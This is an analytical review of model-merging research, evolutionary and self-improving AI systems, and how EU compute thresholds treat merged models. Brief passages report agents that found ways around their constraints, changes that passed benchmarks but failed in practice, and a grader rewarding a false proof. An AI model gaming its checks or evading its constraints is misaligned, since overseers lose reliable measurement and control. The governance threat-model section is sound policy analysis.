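The process used labelled digits throughout. Merging alone could hardly have succeeded, because blending twenty random networks only recombines their initial random weights, whereas mutation can give any weight a value that no network in the archive had.

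Mutation also stops variety from dying out. If every offspring in random pairwise averaging also receives independent noise with variance σ², a weight's variance V follows

Vₜ₊₁ = ½Vₜ + σ²

and the variance settles at 2σ² instead of zero. The noise leaves the seeds' span as well. For a model with seven billion weights and three seeds, on average only three parts in seven billion of the squared length of a random change lie inside the span.

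A second set of runs started from two trained classifiers, one for the digits 0 to 4 and one for 5 to 9. Abrantes and colleagues left out mutation to imitate conditions in large models, and the results were worse than those from random weights. The two sets of runs differ in more than mutation, but the better starting point should have favoured the trained classifiers. The researchers also left mutation out of the language-model experiment on the grounds that "random mutations don't work well on large models", which they treat as known and don't test.

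### A mutation that only recombines

Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Fusion By Evolving Weights of Language Models*, use the word "mutation" for something else. Their method, Evolver, changes one model by adding a scaled difference between two others:

θᵢ\* = θᵢ + F · (θᵣ − θₛ)

The method keeps the new value of each weight with a fixed probability and otherwise restores the old one. The new model replaces its parent only if it scores better on development data.

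In the toy network with three weights, mutating the base model with F = ½ and the difference between the maths and Japanese models gives

(1.0, 2.0, 0.5) + ½ · (0.4, −0.6, −0.4) = (1.2, 1.7, 0.3)

The second weight is now lower than in any of the three models, so the result lies outside their convex hull. Evolver's mutation can also increase variety. If the three models are independent draws from the pool and every weight changes, a weight's variance grows from V to (1 + 2F²)V before selection. But mutation changes each weight in proportion to existing differences between the models. If all the models have the same value for a weight, that difference is zero, and the weight stays the same however many rounds are run.

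Du and colleagues tested Evolver on several language models, most of them small. In emotion classification, it roughly matched an established merging method on some tasks, and combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. These results provide useful evidence for recombination but little evidence about random mutation.

### Random changes to large pretrained models

Newer work challenges the belief that random mutation fails in large models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned all the weights of models with billions of parameters by evolution strategies, which many researchers had thought impractical at that size. In its usual form, an evolution strategy makes N copies of a model, adds random noise εᵢ to each, scores them and moves the original to

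θ′ = θ + (α/N) · Σᵢ Rᵢ εᵢ

where Rᵢ is a copy's score relative to the others and α sets the size of the step. This is a score-weighted merge of the mutants. On average, the sum points in the direction that raises the score, so repeating the step approximates gradient training without calculating a gradient.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that even a single round of guessing can work. They define the density of good solutions near a model θ as the probability that random noise raises its score s by at least a margin m:

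δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

With noise of standard deviation 0.001 added to every weight, this density rose steadily with model size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For a model with seven billion weights, this noise is a vector of length about 84, whereas the two unrelated parents in the leaderboard's most successful recorded merge were only 20 apart. The model probably still works after such a large change because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the few directions in which the loss rises steeply.

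The RandOpt method makes several thousand mutants, keeps the 50 that score best on a small training set and has them vote on each answer. On GSM8K, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 58.8% to 76.4% and a 3-billion-parameter model's from 79.8% to 87.1%. Training a single model on the 50 mutants' answers preserved most of the gain, with scores of 74.9% and 84.3%, but that step uses gradients.

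Some of the improvement is superficial. The larger model had originally solved 19.0% of the test questions but written the answers in the wrong format. The voters correctly answered another 12.3% that the original model had got wrong, while the reverse was true for 0.7%. Voting may explain part of the 12.3%, since the comparison is between one answer from the original model and the majority answer of 50. Voting alone raised the score of a smaller model, already tuned with an evolution strategy, from 42.6% to 61.2%.

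The mutants were also specialists. Across seven tasks, the changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others, so no single mutant was better all round. Averaging 50 independent changes would shrink the noise to about a seventh of its length and move the result back towards the original model, which is one reason to combine the mutants by voting instead.

Gan and Isola trace the effect to pretraining. They trained small networks to continue simple curves, then made random changes to the networks and tested them on a straight line. With no pretraining, the changes did almost nothing useful. After pretraining on many types of curve, some changes produced good continuations of the line. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already so good that no change helped. RandOpt also scored near zero in language models without pretraining, and it gave only small gains in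 models of about half a billion parameters.

These experiments show that mutation can work in large models, but not that it would keep a merging loop improving, because RandOpt mutates a single pretrained model, uses thousands of evaluations and relies mostly on the vote. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* combines mutation with merging, but in a system that also creates new tasks. RandOpt's gains levelled off with more guesses and with larger models. Gan and Isola suggest that further gains may require searching farther from the original weights, where good solutions could again be too rare to find by chance.

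### Merging twelve models instead of two

If random changes are too wasteful, adding more seed models can give a pool new directions. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, using public models that were not designed to be merged. They took four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with three to eight billion parameters, and twelve fine-tuned versions of each. They merged random subsets with six methods and scored the results on sixteen benchmarks. The table gives the average change from the base model in percentage points.

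| Method | 2 models | 4 models | 8 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vectors | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.87 | +1.02 |
| Task vectors with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −2.55 | +0.43 | +1.07 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.00 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −2.70 | −5.36 |

Only the plain task-vector method gained reliably, by about one point. (Its published formula adds the task vectors, but the discussion calls this averaging.) Model Stock pulls the average back towards the base, so it cannot help or hurt much. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which reshape the main directions of the combined change, moved the models much further from the base and made them worse.

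Much of the benefit of a larger pool came from undoing damage done by fine-tuning. A single fine-tuned version scored 1.11 points below its base on average, and only a quarter of the versions beat the base. Going from one model to twelve gained 2.13 points, but the first 1.11 only brought the score back to the base's level.

The remaining gain from adding models shrinks quickly. The curve 1.23 − 2.50/n, where n is the number of models, passes through the task-vector results for two and twelve models and comes within 0.11 points of the results for the four sizes in between. If it continued to hold, an unlimited supply of similar models would add only about 0.2 points to the result for twelve.

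Hitit and colleagues also report that merges beat the best fine-tuned version for three of the four base models. I would not rely on this comparison, because in the same table between 17% and 75% of the individual versions beat the supposed best one. That is impossible, so the reference scores must be too low.

Model-GLUE, a 2024 guide to combining varied Llama-2 models, reports a more optimistic result, an average improvement of 5.61% without further training. It sorts the models into groups that merge well, merges within each group and then joins the groups in a mixture that keeps several sets of weights. The last step makes the system larger, so the figure measures more than merging and isn't directly comparable with Hitit and colleagues' one point.

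### How the gain from each added model shrinks

The scaling law from Wang and colleagues, who made 10,866 merges, allows a more precise estimate. In full, the fitted form is

loss = L\* + B·N^(−β) + A₀·N^(−γ) / (k + b)

where N is in billions of parameters and k is again the number of specialists merged. The first two terms make up the floor. Adding one specialist to k others reduces the loss by

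A / [(k + b)(k + 1 + b)]

with A = A₀·N^(−γ), so the gain falls roughly as 1/k².

For biology text and plain averaging, they estimate L\* = 0.639, B = 0.620, β = 0.372, A₀ = 0.159 and b = 0.023, with γ practically zero. For a base model of seven billion parameters, the formula then gives:

| Specialists merged | Predicted loss | Gain from the last one added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.095 | – |
| 2 | 1.018 | 0.077 |
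| 3 | 0.992 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0.971 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 0.957 | 0.002 |
| No limit | 0.939 | 0 |

After nine specialists, adding more could lower the loss by 0.018 in total. Doubling the size of the base model would lower the floor by 0.068, nearly four times as much, but someone would have to pretrain the larger model and fine-tune a new set of specialists from it.

In the theory behind the law, the average of the task vectors approaches the mean of the distribution from which the specialists come as k grows, and the floor is the loss at that mean. Lowering the floor therefore takes a different distribution, for example one with better-trained specialists, because adding more specialists of the same kind only brings the average closer to the same mean.

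Wang and colleagues also tried sixteen specialists, adding fields such as Korean, medicine and emotion to the original nine. The average loss fell from 0.777 with two specialists to 0.644 with sixteen. They say this follows the same law, but the decline is much slower than 1/k. Adding the last two specialists lowered the loss by 0.007, whereas a 1/k curve matched to the drop from two to four specialists would predict less than 0.002. The law fits the data only if b is about 5, which implies that sixteen specialists closed about two thirds of the gap between the two-specialist loss and the floor. A more varied pool can evidently delay saturation longer than the main experiments suggest.

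Variety doesn't help every task, though, because the added model's knowledge has to be relevant to the task as well as different. With a 32-billion-parameter base, adding one science specialist lowered the loss on other sciences, and maths specialists helped one another a little. But adding maths specialists slightly harmed performance on science, and vice versa.

The law also describes the average over all possible subsets, which can hide losses relative to the best single specialist. In an experiment with five specialists based on Llama 3.1, accuracy on GSM8K averaged 36.9% for single specialists and reached 67.9% when all five were merged. But the best specialist scored 83.5% by itself, so merging it with the other four lowered its accuracy by 15.6 points.

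The other paper by a group under the name Wang, *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, proposes a limit on how many models are worth merging. Wang and colleagues require each model to reduce the variance of the merged weights by at least Δ, and derive

n ≤ σ²(1 − ρ)/Δ

where σ² is the variance of the models' weights and ρ their correlation. This limits the average reduction per model. If the last model added must also meet the requirement, their variance formula gives the stricter condition n(n − 1) ≤ σ²(1 − ρ)/Δ. When the right-hand side is 100, the first rule allows 100 models and the second only ten.

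### Where the new material comes from

Preserving diversity delays saturation by making better use of the seeds. M2N2's language models contain only material from two specialists, and the search's only outside help is more detailed scoring against the answer key. A larger pool raises the level at which merging saturates, but each extra seed adds training that someone did elsewhere. To keep raising that level, people would have to keep supplying usefully different models, as the leaderboard's volunteers did.

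Of these remedies, only mutation removes the limit on which weights a closed pool can reach. But the random noise it adds contains no information about any task, so that information has to come from the scores, and a fixed test can provide only a limited amount. A loop with mutation would therefore still need a continuing supply of new questions and a reliable way to grade the answers.

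## Systems that add new tasks, feedback or training

A merging loop would need new tasks, new training or both to keep improving. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, by Dai, Meinardus and colleagues at Sakana AI, presents AC/DC, a system that merges models while a larger language model keeps writing new tasks for them.

### How AC/DC works

A run starts with three seed models fine-tuned from the same base: a general instruction-following model, a maths specialist and a coding specialist. It produces eight new models in each of 50 generations, or 400 in all. For each new model, the program picks two parents at random and adds a weighted mix of their task vectors to the base.

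It also mutates some of the results. One can write any weight matrix W as a sum

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which each term detects one pattern in the input (v) and produces one pattern in the output (u). The singular value σ sets the strength of the response. AC/DC adds random noise to the first 256 singular values of a matrix. This can take a model outside the linear span of the seeds, but it only strengthens or weakens responses that the matrix already has.

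The program then scores the models on 250 tasks and drops any model that a judge model finds incoherent. It keeps at most 16. The model that solves the most tasks always stays, and the program compares each of the others with every model that solves more tasks than it does. For each comparison, it calculates the share of tasks that the weaker model solves and the stronger one fails, giving hard tasks more weight. The weaker model's score is the average of its three lowest shares. Suppose there are four equally weighted tasks. Model A solves the first three, B solves the first two and C solves only the fourth. B scores 0 because A solves every task B does, while C scores 25%, so the program would keep C before B. M2N2's competition for questions has a similar effect.

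Every five generations, a fixed model with 72 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-72B, writes new tasks. It receives an existing task and an instruction to make it harder, easier or different, depending on how many of the current models solve it. Each new task comes with a program that scores the answers. Three checks follow:

1. A judge model compares the task with the three most similar existing ones and rejects it if it adds too little.
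2. The task writer tries to solve its own task and repairs any faults in the scoring program.
3. If none of the merged models can solve the task, its parent task takes its place.

At the end, the researchers choose a team of three or eight models from those saved during the run, based on which combination solves the most of the roughly 1,100 tasks generated.

### What eight models cover together

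Dai and colleagues judged these teams mainly by their combined coverage. They removed the answer options from the multiple-choice tests because a team could otherwise cover every question by having each member guess a different one. The table gives average coverage on eight benchmarks.

| Model family | Larger model, one attempt | Instruct model, eight attempts | Three seeds, eight attempts in all | Eight AC/DC models |
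|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 61.32 | 71.19 | 72.86 | 70.15 |
| Qwen2.5 | 65.26 | 74.43 | 75.48 | 75.04 |
| Qwen3 | 69.32 | 77.26 | 79.57 | 78.80 |
| DeepSeek | 47.68 | 53.33 | 53.63 | 60.37 |
| Llama 3 | 58.22 | 65.53 | – | 61.44 |

The paper reports that eight AC/DC models cover, on average, 2.04 points more than eight attempts by the instruct model. Nearly all of that lead comes from DeepSeek, since the average lead across the three Qwen families is only 0.37 points. The 2.04-point average excludes Llama 3, which the paper treats separately as a case of seed models that merge badly. Including it would reduce the lead to 0.81 points.

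Sampling the three unmerged seeds eight times is a harder baseline, and it covers more than AC/DC in all three Qwen families. The Qwen3 result is doubtful because it depends on one programming test, MBPP, where the seeds' coverage rose from 81.6% with three attempts to 95.4% with eight. AC/DC is slightly ahead on the other seven tests. Dai and colleagues object that the split of attempts between the seeds was arbitrary and that extra sampling differs from discovering new models. Both points are fair, but this comparison is still needed to determine what merging added.

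The best evidence for merging comes from DeepSeek, where it beat the resampled seeds by 6.74 points. One of the seeds was a base model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so merging may have only made it possible to use skills that the seed already had but couldn't show in a test.

The average lead of 10.19 points over the larger model is inflated because AC/DC had eight attempts at each question and the larger model had one. Limits on answer length also hurt the larger models. On GPQA, which has four options per question, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 8.5%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. Dai and colleagues say that most baseline responses to GPQA exceeded the length limit, while AC/DC had selected its models for giving short answers.

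### Coverage can rise without better models

Sampling the Qwen2 instruct model eight times instead of three raised its coverage from 62.46% to 71.19% without changing the model, because its answers were partly random and it got different questions right on different attempts. Coverage can also rise as models get worse. Three models that each solve the same 60 questions out of 100 cover 60, while three that each solve only 30, with no overlap, cover 90.

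People usually need a single answer, so Dai and colleagues used judge models to choose one of the eight answers on most tests and a reward model to choose on programming tests. AC/DC's published average lead over the larger model then falls from 10.19 points to −0.25, but only the second average includes Llama 3. Most of the lead still disappears when both averages cover the same models. It falls from 10.19 to 0.75 across the four families without Llama 3, and from 8.80 to −0.25 when Llama 3 is included. The single-answer tests also restore the multiple-choice options. Compared with eight attempts by the instruct model, AC/DC leads by 7.92 points for DeepSeek but by almost nothing on average for the three Qwen families.

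On the generated tasks, the best merged model outscored the best seed for Qwen2 (61.3% against 50.6%), Qwen2.5 (63.5% against 56.2%) and Qwen3 (62.6% against 56.6%), but not for DeepSeek (41.8% against 44.2%). The paper reports much larger improvements, up to 78.7%, because it compares the average of the three best merged models with the average of all three seeds, two of which are narrow specialists. The system also used the generated tasks for selection, so the merged models' scores probably include some luck.

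Of the 1,117 tasks in the Qwen2 run, merged models solved 153 that every seed failed, and seeds solved 23 that every merged model failed. In the DeepSeek run, the corresponding counts were 100 and 149. Two of the paper's examples from the Qwen2.5 run show that such counts are hard to interpret.

In one task, the models had to give the probability that two balls drawn from a box are both red, given that at least one is, with instructions to answer without any explanation. The maths specialist gave only an answer, which was wrong. The merged model wrote out its reasoning despite the instructions and got the right answer. The specialist might also have solved the problem if it had written out its reasoning.

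The other task asks for a proof that there is always a prime number between n and 2n when n is greater than 1. The paper presents the merged model's proof as a success, but the proof is wrong. According to the proof, the number "2n! − 1" must have a prime factor between n and 2n. For n = 4 this number is either 47 or 40,319, depending on how one reads the notation, and neither is divisible by 5 or 7. A system that rewards answers like this selects for models that can persuade the grader. Three human reviewers rated 97.8% of a sample of the generated tasks as correct, but they checked whether the tasks made sense, not whether the system graded the answers properly.

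### Whether changing the tasks helped

Dai and colleagues report that evolving tasks beat a static set by 3.62 points of coverage with eight models and by 0.11 points with three. For the static result, they used the models from generation 5 of a Qwen2.5 run, before the tasks first changed, and assumed that progress would have stopped there. They didn't run a separate experiment with static tasks, so the evolving run had 45 more generations of merging as well as new tasks.

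They assume this because an earlier method, Dominated Novelty Search, soon stopped finding many new models worth keeping when it was run on 200 fixed benchmark questions. That method uses the same kind of selection for diversity, so it allows a more direct comparison, on Qwen2. With eight models, AC/DC covers 66.86% and the fixed-question run covers 64.97%. With three, AC/DC covers 58.21% and the fixed-question run covers 58.39%. The two runs differ in the number and subjects of their questions as well as in whether the questions change. New tasks probably help a larger team, but by closer to two points than four.

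The choice of starting tasks matters about as much. AC/DC starts with a few tasks that people selected, including a legal question and a word problem about selling clips that is also in GSM8K's training set. For Qwen2.5, removing a coding task from this set raised average coverage with eight models by 1.38 points but lowered coverage of programming problems. The paper's main Qwen2.5 results match the run without the coding task. Two runs with all four starting tasks averaged lower than eight attempts by the instruct model on every test that used a judge model.

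Removing other parts of AC/DC also lowered coverage in the Qwen2 experiments. With eight models, coverage fell by 1.19 points without mutation, by 1.18 without selection for diversity and by 0.88 without the filter for incoherent models. Removing all three and the check for new tasks that are too similar lowered coverage by 7.02 points. The individual losses are about as large as the effect of changing the starting tasks, so they don't reliably show which component matters most. The combined loss is harder to explain by the choice of starting tasks.

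### Change over 50 generations

A few results bear on whether AC/DC's growth would continue. Dai and colleagues measured the variety of all the tasks generated so far with the Vendi score, which is higher when the tasks' embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text) are more spread out. In a run that could only make tasks harder or different, the score kept rising, but by less each time.

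For most of the run, the system mainly made tasks harder, which it does when the current models solve them easily. This changed sharply at generation 45, when it added 48 different tasks and only 23 harder ones. Dai and colleagues say the system had found the limits of its models' abilities and turned to exploring new kinds of task. They see this as continued innovation because the total of 71 new tasks is comparable with earlier rounds, and they note that average scores on two general knowledge tests were still rising at generation 50.

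Both readings can be right, because the supply of tasks hadn't run out, but the models had stopped mastering them quickly enough to need harder ones. Open-ended capability growth requires the models to keep mastering harder tasks, but at generation 45 merging is still recombining the same three seed models.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that AC/DC mainly finds skills by recombination and that the seed models' capabilities limit the result, although mutation might help. The fixed task writer also limits what the system can explore. They tried a larger writer, Qwen3-235B, but it often ran out of space before finishing a task. It produced 555 tasks instead of more than 1,000, and coverage with eight models fell from 66.86% to 65.46%. They suggest letting the evolved models write the tasks, giving the writer access to web search and adding fine-tuning. They also say that only much longer runs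 could show whether innovation continues at a stable rate.

AC/DC comes closer to Soros and Stanley's conditions than Hu and colleagues' loop does, because its tasks change in response to its models. But the merged models don't create the tasks, and they are never larger than the seed models.

### Training between merges

Adding training to the loop removes the limit the seeds impose. In ColD Fusion, for example, contributors fine-tune a shared model on their own data, a central repository averages the results, and everyone starts the next round from the average. WARP applies a similar cycle to reinforcement learning from human preferences. It merges several separately trained models, moves the result partway back towards the starting model, and repeats.

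Huawei's Pangu Team (2025), in *Pangu Embedded*, describe a cycle of this kind for a model with seven billion parameters. A stronger teacher model first writes solutions to a large collection of problems. In each round, the current model attempts each problem k times, and its difficulty is

C = 1 − (correct attempts / k)

The program favours problems with C slightly below 0.5, trains the model on the teacher's solutions to them and saves several versions, usually from the last pass through the data. It then merges these versions with the model from the previous round:

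θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + λₜδₜ

where δₜ is the average change that training made in round t and λₜ sets how much of it to keep. If a weight was 1.0 before the round and two saved versions have 1.4 and 1.6, the average change is 0.5. With λ = 0.8, the new weight is 1.4.

Adding up the rounds gives

θ_T = θ₀ + λ₁δ₁ + λ₂δ₂ + … + λ_Tδ_T

Every δ comes from gradient training, so if training changed nothing, every δ would be zero and merging would return the starting model. Merging can still help by averaging out differences between the saved versions and by keeping the model close to what it learned earlier. The Pangu Team use it to keep the model close to its earlier learning, because training on a changing selection of problems can make a model forget old skills.

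*Pangu Embedded* reports that its finished model scores 81.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, compared with 79.4% for Qwen3-8B. This comparison doesn't show how much merging contributed, because the teacher's solutions, the choice of problems and the later reinforcement learning could also have affected the score. The choice of problems alone had a large effect in a preliminary experiment, where training on all the data gave 43.3% on AIME and training on a balanced mix of easy and hard problems gave 50.4%.

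Gilestro's experiment separates merging from training more cleanly, and merging didn't raise the final accuracy. In these systems, the new skills come from the training. Merging can help a model accumulate those skills, as in the long sequences of Udandarao and colleagues. It can also spread skills between lineages sooner and protect old ones.

Gains from repeated rounds of training can level off too. The Pangu Team's procedure stops when another round only marginally improves performance on separate validation questions.

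### Feedback from running code and checking answers

After those rounds, the Pangu Team used reinforcement learning with checked answers. For programming problems, the system extracts the code, checks its syntax, runs it and compares the output with the expected output. One version of the reward gives −0.8 for a syntax error, −0.5 for failing every test, 0.1 for passing some and 1.0 for passing all. For mathematics, fixed rules compare the final answer with the correct one, and a language model handles answers that the rules can't interpret. About 95% of the answers this model accepts are correct, and the rest would be rewarded wrongly.

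These checks bring in information that the model can't produce by agreeing with itself. They would also catch many of the errors that a judge model misses, although the false proof above shows that some tasks have no simple check. But a fixed collection of problems teaches a model less as it improves. The training method compares several answers to the same problem and gives answer i an advantage of

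Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of rewards)

If all the sampled answers to a problem earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight independent answers per problem, a model with a 50% chance of success gets all eight right less than 1% of the time. At 90% this rises to 43%, and at 99% to 92%. The model also learns nothing from problems it never solves. The Pangu Team therefore keep adjusting the mix of problems to suit the current model, with about 10% easy, 70% medium and 20% hard. For the learning to continue indefinitely, someone or something would have to keep supplying harder problems.

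Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, is meant to automate the supply of new tasks and feedback through self-play. One model writes small reasoning tasks about programs and learns to solve them, while a Python interpreter checks that the tasks work and that the answers are right. Unlike the majority vote in R-Zero, these checks don't become less reliable as the model trains. The model could still run out of useful tasks to invent, and an interpreter can't check claims about history or medicine.

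The Darwin Gödel Machine changes the program around a language model instead of the model's weights. Sakana AI, which developed it with researchers at the University of British Columbia, describes it as a growing family of software agents that rewrite their own code. The system more than doubled its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, with a gain of 30 percentage points. This gain is far larger than any from repeated merging in a closed pool, but the tests measure different abilities, and the agents also benefit from a capable language model that writes their changes. The starting score and total gain also don't show whether progress was slowing by the end.

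Sakana AI also lists problems it has seen in two years of building self-improving systems. Some evolutionary loops drifted from the situations they were meant for, some changes passed benchmarks but failed in practice, and some agents found ways around their constraints. So an external check doesn't guarantee real improvement, because a system can still learn to exploit what the check doesn't measure.

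Another of the company's projects, Digital Red Queen, replaces a fixed test with opponents. Language models write programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to disable one another inside a simulated computer. Each new program changes what later ones must beat, as species do in the account of Stanley and colleagues. Sakana AI reports that complex strategies emerged, along with a form of convergent evolution, in which separate lines arrive at similar solutions. If separate runs keep arriving at the same few strategies, a changing opponent may not be enough to keep producing novelty.

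### Sakana AI's programme in 2026

In 2026 Sakana AI founded a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab to develop AI that improves the process of building AI. In the first of four planned phases, the company would build models designed to act as agents. It would then use them to automate research. Next, agents would write, test and verify the code of the models they run on. Finally, the methods would become available to countries and institutions with modest computing resources. Sakana emphasises getting more improvement from fewer trials. Its announcement lists the Darwin Gödel Machine and five other projects as the lab's foundations, none of which works mainly by merging models.

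Sakana AI has also decided to pretrain its own models. At a symposium in Tokyo on 26 October, Takuya Akiba, its chief scientist and the lead author of its 2024 paper on evolutionary merging, announced a series of language models provisionally named Sakana Sawara. The company expects to release the first, Sawara Small, in spring 2027 if development goes well (Sakana AI, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Names Sakana Sawara as Its Model Pretraining Project* (2026), AI agents will help plan the pretraining experiments.

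Sakana AI already trains models built by others. Its *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) presents a 30-billion-parameter model based on an open base model from NVIDIA. Sakana AI gave the base model further pretraining and then post-training, the later stages that shape how a model behaves. The resulting model averages higher across 25 benchmarks than an NVIDIA model with four times as many parameters. It does best at web research and at answering from long documents, but its scores on questions it must answer from memory improved little.

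Sakana AI has given several reasons for pretraining its own model. Its chief executive, David Ha, told the symposium that Japan's independence in AI depends on being able to pretrain models, adapt them to Japanese values and combine them with the best models from elsewhere. EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026) adds that building from scratch gives the company control over the training data and methods. Faisal (2026), in *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model*, quotes Ha as saying that pretraining is all the company still lacks to be "a full-stack company". In an interview reported by 凤凰网's *获英伟达投资，Sakana AI CEO称基础模型贬值最快、从零训练已可行* (2026), Ha said that the company had initially made a strategic choice not to spend money on large foundation models, but that training them from scratch had since become practical. These reasons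 concern independence, control and cost, so the decision to pretrain isn't evidence that the company found a limit to what merging can achieve.

### Ingredients compared

The table compares what each ingredient can add to a merging loop. The gains come from different tests and models, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

| Ingredient | Source of new information | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Merging in a closed pool | None beyond the seeds, apart from test scores | The greedy loops of Hu and colleagues reached their best averages in generation 2 or 3 |
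| Selection for diversity | More detailed use of the same test answers | Removing it cost AC/DC 1.18 points of coverage; M2N2 lost variety more slowly than a plain genetic algorithm |
| Random mutation | None in the noise; scores determine which changes survive | Removing it cost AC/DC 1.19 points of coverage |
| More seed models | Training that someone did elsewhere | Going from two models to twelve gained about one point in the tests of Hitit and colleagues, with shrinking returns |
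| New tasks | A fixed larger model, plus programs and judge models that score answers | AC/DC covered 3.62 points more than an early version of itself and 1.89 more than a run on fixed questions; the variety of its tasks grew more slowly over time |
| Training between merges | New data or a teacher's solutions | The best method of Udandarao and colleagues improved through 100 tasks; in Gilestro's experiment, merging didn't raise the final level |
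| Checked answers | Answer keys, software tests and running code | The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points on SWE-bench without merging; a fixed set of problems teaches less as a model improves |

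## What the evidence means for the oversight of AI development

If repeated merging could produce new abilities without limit, it would undermine many government rules for advanced AI. Those rules apply to models that took an enormous amount of computation to train, and merging takes very little. Someone with a gaming computer could download ordinary models and keep merging them until one could break into computer networks or help design a pathogen, and the rules wouldn't require anyone to test that model before it was used.

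### The threat model, step by step

This worry rests on five claims:

1. Anyone can get the models. This is true of open-weight models, which developers let people download, and the software for merging them is free.
2. Merging takes little computing power and data. This is also true. Averaging two models with seven billion weights takes roughly 20 billion arithmetic operations, a trivial amount for a home computer. Searching for a good merge costs more, because a program has to test each candidate. If 1,000 candidates each answer 1,000 questions in about 500 tokens, at two operations per weight per token, the search takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations. The lowest fixed threshold in the European rules described below is about 4,800 times higher.
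3. Repeated merging keeps producing new abilities. The evidence is against this. The greedy loops of Hu and colleagues reached their best averages in generation 2 or 3, and no experiment has shown merged models using one newly gained ability to form another, round after round.
4. Some of the new abilities are dangerous. Merging can combine skills, such as Japanese and mathematics, so it could presumably combine one model's knowledge of chemistry with another's skill at planning. But it can't supply a fact that no seed model contains, and test scores convey too little information to fill such gaps.
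5. Rules triggered by large training runs miss the result. This is mostly true, but it applies to any cheap modification, including a small amount of fine-tuning.

The argument for unlimited danger fails at the third claim. A smaller risk remains, because someone with little money can merge open models to combine their existing capabilities. The same person could also do this by fine-tuning one model or running two side by side, so rules aimed only at merging would prevent little.

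### How compute thresholds treat merged models

The EU's AI Act uses training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), to help decide which models need the most scrutiny. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must evaluate it, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a rough test of whether a model that generates language or images counts as general-purpose. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

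Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that compute figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

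When a provider merges weights while developing its own model, the European Commission's guidelines treat the result as a later stage of the same model, so the provider's existing duties continue. In an annex on estimating cumulative compute, the Commission tells providers to include the compute that trained the merged weights. This is stricter than the rule for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, because providers don't have to count the compute that trained the teacher model.

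The part on modifiers doesn't mention merging. The Commission explains the one-third test by noting that modifications typically involve training on additional data, but merging involves none. It is therefore unclear what someone who merges other people's models should count toward the one-third threshold.

A base model with seven billion weights, trained on 18 trillion tokens of text (the amount in one of the Commission's examples), takes about 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train under the guidelines' formula, 6 × weights × tokens. Someone who modifies it would have to use more than 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP to become a provider. If someone merges two fine-tuned versions of this model and only the work of merging counts, even the search through 1,000 candidates uses about 0.001% of the original compute. If all the training behind the second parent counts, including the base model's, the figure is about 100%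 and the person becomes a provider. That reading would cover most merges on Hugging Face that pass the Act's other tests, so it doesn't fit the phrase "exceptional circumstances" well.

Counting a shared base separately for each parent would also distort the 10²⁵ rule. Merging 14 fine-tuned versions of this small model would bring the total to 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a presumption of systemic risk. Counting the base once makes more sense, but the Commission doesn't say which method it expects.

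The Act also treats a model as posing systemic risk, regardless of the compute used to train it, if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Act could therefore cover a merged model that became dangerously capable, but the Commission would have difficulty finding it, because only the compute thresholds currently trigger a provider's duty to notify the Commission.

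The rules also apply only to people who place a model on the EU market. Uploading a model to a public repository can count as placing it on the market, and so can using it internally to provide a service to others. Someone who merges models at home for private use would generally fall outside the rules, whatever the threshold.

### How loosely compute tracks capability

Compute thresholds have another weakness, which would exist even without model merging. The evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), discusses which measurements could help developers control the pace of progress.

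Kaplan argues that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his post. A model's pretraining loss is therefore a much better guide to what it can do than its total training compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use that threshold to identify frontier models. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers also need it for experiments.

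Pretraining loss also fails to capture some capability gains. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Kaplan says this is because the loss doesn't reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

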